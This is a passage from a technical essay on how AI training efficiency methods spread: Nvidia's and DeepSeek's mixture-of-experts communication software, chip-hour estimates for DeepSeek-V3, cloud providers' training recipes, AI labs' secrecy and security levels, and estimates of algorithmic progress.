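The standard method on 64 H100s takes almost exactly the calculated time. Going from 8 to 16 H100s increases the data each chip sends by only 7%, but the transfer takes more than four times as long because each machine holds 8 chips, so tokens now have to cross to a second machine.

HybridEP saves time partly by avoiding duplicates. If three of a token's experts are in the same distant machine, the standard method sends three copies across the slow link. HybridEP sends one and copies it after arrival. On 64 chips, HybridEP halves the time on the H100 but cuts it by only 27% on the GB200. Nvidia's free software therefore helps the older chip more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the company's motive were purely commercial. With HybridEP on both chips, the GB200 is still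 almost seven times as fast as the H100 because of its links.

A developer can also reduce the traffic by changing the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper from DeepSeek, describes how the company designed each part of the model around the limits of its hardware. For example, V3's router may choose experts on at most four machines per token, so a token never needs more than four copies on the slow network. Nvidia's two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, instead compress each token before the dispatch and expand it again after the combine step. Compressing tokens to a quarter of their length would shrink the 462 MB to 116 MB. Nvidia recommends using the savings to add more experts and send each token to more of them, which makes the model more accurate with the same resources.

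### Keeping the chips busy

Chips can keep working during a transfer if they have something else to calculate. DeepSeek's schedule for V3, called DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other's tokens are being sent. In the backward pass, an expert has to compute the gradients for its inputs before the next transfer can start, but the gradients for its own weights can wait. The software can compute those later, when the chip would otherwise be idle.

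Megatron Core has a similar schedule. Nvidia reports that, for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, this schedule cut the time chips spend waiting for expert transfers from 30–40% of each training step to under 5%. The 30–40% figure already includes the gain from a faster transfer library. Going from 35% to 5% would shorten each step by nearly a third.

Overlapping also has drawbacks. The H100 benchmark used DeepEP, a communication library from DeepSeek that reserves part of each chip for transfers, which makes matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient. Overlapping also needs extra memory for tokens in transit, and memory is already scarce. An H100 has 80 GB. Nvidia calculates that DeepSeek-V3 would need 199.5 GB per chip without memory-saving techniques such as storing activations in 8 bits and recomputing some of them.

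Small matrices are another source of waste. If a chip holds 4,096 tokens and each goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets only 128 tokens on average, but chips need thousands per multiplication to reach full speed. With expert parallelism, each expert also receives tokens from the other chips, which raises the average to 8,192 with 64 chips. A chip with four experts still runs four separate multiplications, though, and part of the chip sits idle towards the end of each one. Grouped multiplication runs all four together, so the idle part can work on another expert's tokens.

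The router also has to spread tokens evenly. If one of 64 chips receives 50% more tokens than average, the other 63 wait for it and the expert computation takes 50% longer. Without a correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get little training.

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used two methods to balance the load across experts. It capped the number of tokens per expert, and a token whose chosen experts were both full skipped the experts and went on to the next layer. It also added a penalty to the training loss, calculated by multiplying each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router assigns it, then averaging over the experts. With four experts, the penalty is 0.0625 if each gets a quarter of the tokens at an average probability of 0.25, but 0.25 if one expert gets all the tokens with a probability of 1, so training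 favours an even spread.

However, a strong penalty makes the router choose worse experts. Hwang, Cui and colleagues (2022) found in *Tutel* that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 37.8% to 34.7%. Even with a suitable weight, the load on the experts varied by up to a factor of 4.38 within a single training run. DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses a different method, which slightly raises the scores of underused experts and slightly lowers those of overloaded ones. Megatron Core offers both methods and can also copy a busy expert to a less busy chip.

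### From Google to Microsoft, DeepSeek and Nvidia

The idea of mixing experts dates from the early 1990s. Nvidia and a 2026 survey, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, credit GShard, which Google published in June 2020, with expert parallelism. Lepikhin and colleagues used GShard to train a 600-billion-parameter model to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, or 22 core-years. Their best model without experts had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235 core-years, and translated less well. Part of the difference in core-years may come from the software, since they trained the smaller model with GPipe, Google's older pipeline system.

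GShard was an extension to XLA, the compiler that Google uses for its TPUs. A developer specified how to divide a few important matrices, and the compiler determined how to divide the rest. This probably helped Google and its cloud customers first. Developers with Nvidia chips could read the paper but needed other software to use the method.

Microsoft supplied software for mixture-of-experts models in 2022 with DeepSpeed-MoE, an addition to its DeepSpeed library, and then with Tutel. Hwang and colleagues at Microsoft criticised earlier software, including DeepSpeed-MoE, for performing poorly when run across many chips. In their tests, data transfers between chips took 34% of a mixture-of-experts layer's time on 16 chips and 57% on 256. Tutel chooses the best way to divide and transfer the work at each step as the load changes. It ran a single layer 4.96 times as fast as the previous best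 software on 16 A100s and 5.75 times as fast on 2,048.

The gain for a whole model was much smaller. On 128 chips, Tutel trained an image model 1.55 times as fast as Fairseq, a free research toolkit from Meta. Microsoft released Tutel's code, and Fairseq and DeepSpeed adopted it. Microsoft ran the tests on Azure, where Tutel could help it sell computing time, but anyone with a cluster of Nvidia chips could use the software.

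DeepSeek described its communication design in the V3 report of December 2024 and released DeepEP, a library for expert parallelism, in February 2025. DeepEP has one set of programs for training and another for running finished models, where a quick reply matters more than total throughput. According to *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), the first version sends data between machines with NVSHMEM. Nvidia, a DeepSeek supplier, had already released this communication library for free.

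Nvidia added DeepEP's training programs to Megatron Core. It also wrote HybridEP, which follows the same principle as DeepEP and is designed for Nvidia's newer systems as well. Its code is in a branch of DeepSeek's own DeepEP repository on GitHub. Nvidia calls its overlapping schedule "DualPipe-like" and cites a description of it from March 2025, three months after the V3 report.

Nvidia and DeepSeek both benefited. Nvidia obtained tested software from a demanding user, and it now uses DeepSeek-V3 as a benchmark to show what its newest chips can do. DeepSeek gave up some of its advantage over other developers, but Nvidia's engineers now work on making models with DeepSeek's design run faster. Other developers got the results of both companies' work for free.

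Support for expert parallelism is now moving into lower-level software. *NCCL EP* (March 2026) proposes a common interface for it within NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between chips. The second version of DeepEP also runs on NCCL. *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents another expert-parallelism library, designed for large groups of connected chips called superpods.

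None of these libraries came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so secrecy at those two companies could not have prevented their release. DeepSeek's decision to publish made a difference, since Megatron Core uses DeepSeek's library and follows its schedule. Without DeepSeek, Nvidia would probably have developed something similar, because Microsoft had already shown in 2022 that overlapping transfers with computation was useful, but it might have taken longer than three months.

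### What DeepSeek-V3 would take to train now

DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares this total with 30.84 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, and mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

The arithmetic supports DeepSeek. By the rule of thumb, pretraining took

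6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is between 11 and 12 times less than Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. The reported chip-hours differ by a factor of 11, so the number of operations alone could explain the gap. DeepSeek's hours also imply that each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second. In 2026, Nvidia measured 1,412 tokens per second for the same model on H100s, using software that anyone can download. This does not verify DeepSeek's accounts, but it shows that a run of this size was feasible in the time reported.

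On newer chips, Nvidia reports 1,233 teraFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 and 1,048 on the GB200. At the GB300's speed, pretraining would take roughly

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.233 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 0.74 million GB300-hours

This is somewhat too low, because Nvidia counts about 17% more operations per token than the rule of thumb, which leaves out some of the work in the attention blocks. Nvidia also gives the speed in tokens, 4,730 per second per chip, which avoids the problem:

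14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (4,730 × 3,600) ≈ 0.87 million GB300-hours

The table applies the same calculation to Nvidia's other results. Except for the H800's hours, which DeepSeek reported, all the chip-hours are approximate.

| Chip and number format | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H800, mostly 8-bit (DeepSeek's own run) | 1,540 | 2.66 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,412 | 2.91 million |
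| GB200, BF16 | 3,298 | 1.25 million |
| GB200, 8-bit | 4,020 | 1.02 million |
| GB300, 8-bit | 4,730 | 0.87 million |

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has slower links within a machine. Nvidia's 2026 software therefore did no better on this generation of chips than DeepSeek's private software did in 2024, and the threefold drop in chip-hours since then depends on newer chips. The free software is still a large gain for other developers, who can now use H100s to come within about 10% of DeepSeek's speed without writing their own.

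Training is 3.35 times as fast on the GB300 as on the H100. The GB300's rated 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 for other changes. These include faster links, more memory, and software that Nvidia wrote or tuned for the new system, such as HybridEP and a way of starting many kernels at once. Nvidia did not test the new chips with the old software, so its results don't show how much the hardware and software each contributed. On the GB200, training was 22% faster in 8 bits than in BF16, but the two runs also divided the model differently and used different batch sizes, so the number format may not account for the whole difference.

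Even with this software, a mixture-of-experts model leaves much of its chips' computing capacity unused. In Nvidia's June 2026 results, DeepSeek-V3 reaches about 19% of the 8-bit peak on H100s, compared with about 41% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama needs 11 times as many operations per token, yet the H100s process only 4.3 times as many tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3. The settings of the two tests differ, but the comparison suggests that waiting and other overheads eliminate more than half of the theoretical speedup.

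Nvidia's figures also come from its own benchmarks of chips it sells, and it did not train DeepSeek-V3 to completion. It used 256 chips for the GB200 and GB300 tests, chose the best settings it could find, and forced the router to spread tokens evenly. In a real run, some experts get more tokens than others, and chips fail. DeepSeek's training hours come from a real run, so the actual gain from the newer chips is probably less than threefold.

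Whether the newer chips also save money depends on their price. At $2 per H800-hour, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.3 million. If GB300s matched their benchmark performance throughout the run, using them would be cheaper as long as each chip rented for less than about $6.10 an hour.

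## What cloud providers pass on, and what they hold back

Most developers who want to train on recent chips rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider earns more when customers' training runs succeed, so it supplies know-how along with the machines. It offers tested settings, tuned libraries, benchmark results, software that restarts a run after a fault, and clusters with the network already set up. Large customers also get help from the provider's engineers. Customers can download some of this and use it elsewhere, but the rest is available only while they rent.

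### What customers receive

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells SageMaker HyperPod, a managed cluster for training. In December 2024 it added recipes, ready-made configurations for training well-known open models such as Llama 3.1 405B. In *Announcing Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes* (2024), AWS says it has already tested the software, which is meant to save customers weeks of experimenting. According to *SageMaker HyperPod recipes*, a recipe automates the whole training process, from loading data to saving checkpoints, which are copies of a run's state that allow it to restart. Customers get the recipes and launch scripts from a public code repository.

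Fast recovery from machine failures saves a lot of money on a large cluster. Suppose a machine fails once a day during a run on 1,000 chips, and engineers need three hours to notice, replace it and restart. The run loses an eighth of its time, or $6,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. If software does the same job in 15 minutes, the run loses about 1% of its time.

AWS says HyperPod can cut training time by up to 40%. On the same number of chips, that would have the same effect as raising utilisation from 35% to 58%. But the 40% figure is a maximum, and customers can't use it to work out how many tokens per second a recipe will process.

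Google is more specific. Its free library MaxText, written in the JAX framework, trains language models on Google's TPU chips and on Nvidia's chips. MaxText's *Optimized models tiering* lists recipes with the speeds Google measured. The table shows some of these recipes. Trillium is the sixth generation of TPU, and v5p is an older chip.

| Model | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Utilisation |
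|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 Trillium | 7,207 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 256 Trillium | 960 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 Trillium | 123 | 39% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (mixture of experts) | 256 Trillium | 1,326 | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 512 v5p | 692 | 65% |

Google has since changed how it counts the operations in attention blocks, which affects some older utilisation figures, so tokens per second are safer to compare. Nvidia's June 2026 figure for Llama 3.1 405B was 326 tokens per second on an H100 in 8 bits, against 123 on a Trillium chip in 16 bits. Customers can therefore work out before renting that Trillium is cheaper for this model only if its price is less than 38% of the H100's, or about 75 cents an hour if an H100 costs $2.

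Microsoft's DeepSpeed library runs on any cloud with suitable chips. Microsoft offers it on its own cloud, Azure, in a ready-made container (a package of compatible software), with tools for cheaper fine-tuning and other tasks. Microsoft also published results for ZeRO stage 3, DeepSpeed's method of dividing a model's parameters among chips. Each A100 chip reached over 157 teraFLOP/s on models from 175 billion to 2 trillion parameters, with part of the data moved to the memory of ordinary processors. For the 175-billion-parameter model, DeepSpeed (2022) reported a peak of 204 teraFLOP/s per chip on 256 chips, or 66% of the A100's rated speed. If that figure counts recomputed activations, as Nvidia's did in 2021, the share without them is about 49%.

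DeepSpeed's peak is far above the 44 teraFLOP/s that Narayanan and colleagues measured on 1,536 A100s, probably in large part because each chip in the DeepSpeed run processed 32 short sequences at a time instead of one longer sequence. A customer whose model learns poorly from very large batches could not use DeepSpeed's settings.

More recently, Microsoft described how it trained a Llama model with 405 billion parameters on 8,192 chips. It credits fast links within each rack, a network that carries 100 GB per second per chip between racks, and a way of splitting the model across chips that matches this layout. Other customers can copy this split only if their clusters have a similar network.

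### Drawing customers away from Nvidia's software

A provider that rents out Nvidia chips can leave much of the software to Nvidia. Microsoft, for example, tested Nvidia's NeMo Megatron framework with a 530-billion-parameter model on 175 Azure machines. Amazon and Google also rent out their own chips, Trainium and the TPU, and must supply software for customers used to CUDA.

Suppose a different chip would cut the cost of the $4.8 million run in the earlier example by 30%, or $1.4 million. If moving the training code takes five engineers a year, at $400,000 each, the move costs $2 million and the customer stays with Nvidia. If a tested recipe reduces the work to two engineers for a month, the move costs about $67,000 and the customer should switch. A laboratory that spends billions would switch either way. Recipes therefore matter most to smaller customers, and a provider with its own chip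 has a strong reason to publish them.

AWS customers can move between Nvidia chips and Trainium "with a simple recipe change", according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod Recipes Overview*. AWS built the software behind the recipes partly on Nvidia's NeMo, so Nvidia's free code helps customers move off Nvidia's chips. Developers can also run PyTorch models on Trainium3, the latest version, after changing one line of code, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. That change probably gets a model running, but reaching full speed may take new kernels. Developers can write these with the Neuron Kernel Interface, part of Amazon's Neuron software for Trainium. The interface gives researchers direct access to the chip's instructions, and Amazon also funds their work through a grant programme, according to Data Phoenix.

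Google's advice also covers model design. Ironwood, the TPU generation after Trillium, multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 × 256. Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* recommends attention heads whose size is a multiple of 256, because smaller ones can leave half of the multiplication unit idle in part of the attention calculation. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs* lists common model proportions, partly taken from public teaching material. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model usually has 4 to 32 times as many experts as each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, with 256 experts and 8 per token, is at the top of that range.

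Ironwood is also the first TPU with circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Google Cloud published instructions for training in this format, but as with Nvidia's formats, customers need the new chip to benefit.

Published results also serve as advertising. In a comparison with other companies' results, Google reported utilisation of 44–56% on its TPU v4, against 32–39% for large models on Nvidia's A100. Utilisation alone doesn't show which chip is cheaper.

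Google's free MaxText library also helps its competitor Nvidia sell chips to developers who prefer JAX. Nvidia distributes a version of the library for its own chips. In a sample run on 128 of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model processed 1,052 tokens per second per chip, compared with 960 in Google's Trillium result.

### Early hardware and private tools

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A training method that attracts customers to a provider's cloud may also help competitors of these models, so the provider has some reason to hold it back.

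Outsiders can't easily tell which internal tools a provider withholds, but Google's published lists give a clue. Google Cloud offers Ironwood recipes for models from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba, but lists none for Gemini, Google's own frontier model. The recipes therefore show how to train models whose design is already public.

Preferential access to hardware is easier to see. Google ran its first TPUs in its own data centres from 2015 and began renting TPUs to customers in 2018. Amazon has dedicated its Rainier data centre campus to Anthropic, according to Mint's *Explained*.

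Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it only a weak reason to withhold methods. Bloomberg puts the stake at about 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If a published method reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion, Amazon would lose $90 million. Anthropic's business as a customer is a stronger reason. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036, or about $11 billion a year, and Amazon also earns fees when it resells Anthropic's models. If AWS gave away Anthropic's kernels against its wishes, it would put later contracts at risk.

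The conflict is sharper where a provider's own models compete with its customers'. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that cloud providers could favour their own models. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. If so, these providers can hold back a competitor by limiting its access to chips while still publishing recipes.

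### Anthropic's work on Amazon's chips

Frontier laboratories also help providers improve their chips and software. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amazon gave it a first-generation Trainium chip to try over a weekend. According to Semafor, an Anthropic employee found a flaw that weekend in the chip's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip.

The collaboration has since grown. When Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion in 2024, Anthropic said it was writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Neuron and working with Amazon's chip designers. In 2026 Amazon said the two engineering teams were in contact almost daily, on everything from small optimisations to the design of future chips. It also said Anthropic's feedback was "benefitting other AWS customers".

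This is plausible for some of the work. Once Amazon fixes a compiler flaw, everyone who updates the compiler benefits, and contributions to Neuron can reach other customers in the same way. Improvements to the chip reach anyone who rents the next version, including OpenAI, which is to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity under a $50 billion deal. Anthropic's advice may therefore lower its main competitor's training costs.

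Anthropic can run the kernels it writes for its own models on rented chips without giving Amazon the code. Neither company said in its announcement who owns these kernels or whether other customers will ever get them.

The contracts Anthropic published with its stock market filing don't settle the question either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the 33 exhibits, which include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip designer Broadcom. None of the contract types it lists is a joint engineering agreement. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. Terms on ownership could be in those parts or in contracts it did not file.

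Amazon has no shareholder vote it could use to press Anthropic to release its improvements. According to Mint, it also has no board seat and cannot send an observer to meetings. But Anthropic has reason to share some improvements, because it wants Amazon to maintain the software Anthropic relies on, and Amazon is more likely to maintain code that many customers use.

Anthropic also trains and runs models on Google's TPUs and on chips from Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. Its engineers can therefore recognise when a method for one company's chip would work on another's. Every supplier they advise may learn from them, even if they never share code.

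### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods

OpenAI and Microsoft have published more about their terms, though only in summary. Microsoft (2025) said in January that it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot. In October 2025 OpenAI set out separate terms for research, which it defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft's rights to this research would last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The research category excluded intellectual property in data centre hardware and software, and Microsoft kept its rights to that property.

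The summary does not explain which category efficiency methods belong to. A new optimiser is presumably research, but a faster library for sending data between chips could count as research or as data centre software.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so OpenAI can also license them to others. The published terms do not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to those methods still end in 2030. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes from the new wording that the AGI condition no longer applies, but he is interpreting a summary rather than the contract.

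Azure customers can buy access to OpenAI's finished models, but these summaries don't mention giving them its training methods. Microsoft can use the underlying intellectual property in its own products. It has good reason to protect the methods because it is a major shareholder and receives part of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. But the arrangement allows OpenAI's secrets to reach Microsoft's engineers, and Microsoft publishes training software and sells computing time to OpenAI's competitors. Even if Microsoft never publishes a secret method, its engineers may learn from it which ideas are worth trying.

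### Code that stays available and services that can be refused

To run a recipe as a hosted job, a customer needs an AWS account and a quota, which is permission to use a certain number of machines. In its *SageMaker training jobs pre-training tutorial (GPU)*, AWS tells customers to request a quota of one machine with eight A100s and one with eight H100s. AWS can refuse the request, set the price, record how many machines the customer uses and for how long, or close the account. A government that regulates AWS could require it to do any of these things.

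AWS has no such control over the recipe itself. GitLink, a Chinese code-sharing site, has a copy of version 2.0.0 of AWS's recipe collection. It also has a copy of the software the recipes run on, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod training adapter for NeMo*, which a developer can install with one command. These copies would remain if AWS deleted the originals. If AWS stopped publishing updates, the copies would gradually become less useful as new chips and models came out. However, other developers could update them, and an old recipe still works on the chips AWS wrote it for.

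A customer that AWS turns away therefore loses the chips, the automatic repairs and the support, but keeps the settings and the code. How useful the code is depends on what other hardware the customer can get. Kernels for Trainium are of little use without Trainium chips, which Amazon rents out through its own cloud. Google has less control over MaxText, because developers can run it on Nvidia chips from other providers. Google encouraged users of an early version to "fork and modify" it, meaning to copy the code and change it. Google's advice on the proportions of a model is the hardest to withdraw, because anyone who has read it can apply it on any chip.

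## What laboratories can still keep secret, and how much delay it buys

Suppliers have good reasons to publish number formats, kernels and parallel training libraries, but they know little about how a frontier laboratory chooses its training data. How long secrecy can delay other developers therefore depends on what share of each year's efficiency gain comes from the laboratories' own methods, and on how soon other developers learn those methods.

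### Which methods suppliers spread

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 techniques used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and sorted them into six categories. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) For each technique, he used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The table shows his categories alongside the way such methods usually spread. The last column and the last row are not from his paper.

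| Kind of method | Barnett's category | How it usually reaches other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, faster algorithms for each step | Efficiencies | Chip makers release them, often with a new chip |
| Parallelism | Scaling training | Suppliers add it to free libraries |
| Layers, activation functions, position encodings | Architecture | Open-weight developers publish it, then suppliers support it |
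| Optimisers, loss functions | Training | Papers describe the method, but the best settings often stay private |
| Dividing compute between model size and data | Scaling laws | Laboratories published the main results but keep newer ones |
| Selecting, mixing and tokenising data | Data and tokenisation | Open datasets exist, but frontier laboratories disclose little |
| Reinforcement learning methods, failed experiments | None | Some open developers publish methods; hardly anyone publishes failures |

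Suppliers are well placed to do the work in the first two rows. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they compute the same result faster. A few training steps are enough to check that such a technique is harmless, but they may need a lot of chips. The experiments for ZeRO, Microsoft's way of dividing a model's memory among chips, are in this group, although they ran on hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 teraFLOP/s, equal to about 400 V100s. A chip maker or cloud provider has the chips and doesn't need a laboratory's data. Number formats take more effort because rounding changes the result, so Nvidia had to train on trillions of tokens to show that NVFP4 worked.

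Laboratories can keep a model's architecture secret only if they don't release its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its architecture, because the model cannot run without it. Outsiders may also be able to infer part of a closed model's architecture from its benchmark scores and response times, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whereas a subtle training trick can be almost invisible from outside.

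Data mixtures and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) are harder for a supplier to share usefully. Thousands of customers can use the same kernel for matrix multiplication, but the right proportion of code to textbooks depends on what a model is for, and the right learning rate depends on its size. Nvidia publishes data and reinforcement learning environments with its Nemotron models, but these reflect its own recipe, and frontier laboratories may have better ones.

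OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A competitor who learned exactly what they had bought would still have to pay for something similar.

Failed experiments may be laboratories' best-protected knowledge. The same Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Only a developer with a large cluster finds out which ones. Papers and finished models don't reveal what the developer tried and dropped, so followers have to repeat many of the failures at their own expense.

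### How private methods reach shared software

Open-weight developers spread training methods most directly. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail and released DeepEP, its communication library. Of the 17 techniques Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

Closed laboratories release tools as well. In 2021 OpenAI published Triton, a programming language for writing fast kernels with much less effort than in CUDA. Its creator, Philippe Tillet, had started it as a doctoral student at Harvard. PyTorch's compiler now generates Triton code, so many developers use Triton without writing any themselves. Triton does not reveal which kernels OpenAI wrote with it or how OpenAI trains its models, but it makes it easier for everyone else to write their own kernels. OpenAI benefits from Triton much as Meta benefits from PyTorch.

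Suppliers also learn from their customers' problems, as they did from DeepSeek's requests to chip makers and Anthropic's advice to Amazon. A chip designer who hears the same complaint from several laboratories knows what to fix without seeing their code.

Employees who change jobs can't legally take code with them, but they remember which ideas worked and often which ones didn't. Job changes are therefore one of the few ways knowledge of failures can spread.

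Other researchers may also discover the same method independently, which can be cheap. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. At the illustrative rates used earlier, that would cost $64 today. FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about $1,000. Barnett calculates that about half of the techniques would still have been possible if nobody could own more than eight H100s. Capping total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have had a similar effect.

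These figures understate the difficulty because they cover only the experiments in the first paper on each technique, leaving out failures and later tests on larger models. Barnett also had to exclude closed models, whose methods may have taken far more compute. The number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year among techniques that needed a significant number. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million at the same rates. A company could afford that, but few university groups could.

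### What it takes to protect a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how laboratories could prevent leaks and theft, using a workshop and interviews with experts. They identify 44 ways an adversary could obtain an algorithmic insight. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The researchers added the other six mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation or leave it visible on a screen, which is impossible with a file of billions of numbers.

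Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that spends up to $1 billion on a single operation. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning employees learn only what they need for their own work.

Suppose a laboratory has a secret recipe for training with less compute, and a researcher on its data team needs to know how the recipe depends on the choice of data. Her access depends on the laboratory's level of secrecy. At level 1 she can read the whole recipe. At level 2 the recipe's owners send her a summary, and at level 3 the summary has to go through a channel that records every transfer. At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, and each team's files have their own encryption keys. At level 5 the teams work in separate facilities, and she doesn't know who works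 on the recipe.

The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice, and level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. Level 4 adds restrictions on foreign travel, publications and remote work. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods, may require some employees to live on site, and might be impossible without government help. The experts broadly agreed that such measures would slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown.

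Suppliers appear in the RAND study mainly as weak points. For example, a cloud provider may hold a laboratory's research code, and the laboratory's own systems contain outside software. At security level 5, a laboratory would use different vendors for different compartments. That would make it hard to work with one chip supplier as closely as Anthropic does with Amazon, so strong security might make the laboratory somewhat less efficient as well as slower.

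The study deals only with loss of confidentiality, so it does not cover methods that suppliers develop and publish themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave the likelihood of independent discovery for others to assess. Yet suppliers published two of their examples of algorithmic insights, ZeRO and FP8 training, so perfect security at OpenAI would not have kept either secret.

### How large the gains are

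The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. They started from a scaling law based on a model's number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and added the year *Y*:

loss = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and Y₀ is a reference year. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to data on past models. If *a* and *b* are positive, models with the same *N* and *D* get better each year. The formula assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large models and that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. It covers only pretraining, and MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, points out that the approach does not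 measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

Ho later collected other estimates in his essay for Epoch AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho co-wrote, gives sixfold as its main result. Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a median of 16-fold and guessed 20-fold overall. Ho himself now guesses tenfold, which includes some gains made after pretraining.

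| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last two ranges are meant to contain the true value with 80% probability, the others with 95%.

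Scher's high figure comes from picking a level of capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to match it falls. This shows how fast followers catch up, which is what matters for secrecy. But the figure includes gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output, and it is noisy because it rests on few data points. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

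### Where the gains come from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 came from the two published changes described earlier, the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, rather than from many small secret tricks that laboratories could control. The total gain was 3,360-fold. The Transformer alone accounts for a factor of 352, and all changes other than these two together account for a factor of only about 2.6.

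The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale. In small experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Some of the apparent yearly progress may therefore come from using a 2017 method in ever larger training runs. In its essay, Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but notes that the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

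Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the rest comes from better data, though he admits he offers no detailed evidence. If he is right, a large share of the gain comes from data improvements, which suppliers spread poorly.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes tries to quantify the different sources of that progress. He estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain in efficiency since 2018. He also considers methods for handling long texts, better use of hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning that don't fit a measure of efficiency. He argues that gains from better use of hardware are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't be stored in less than one bit.

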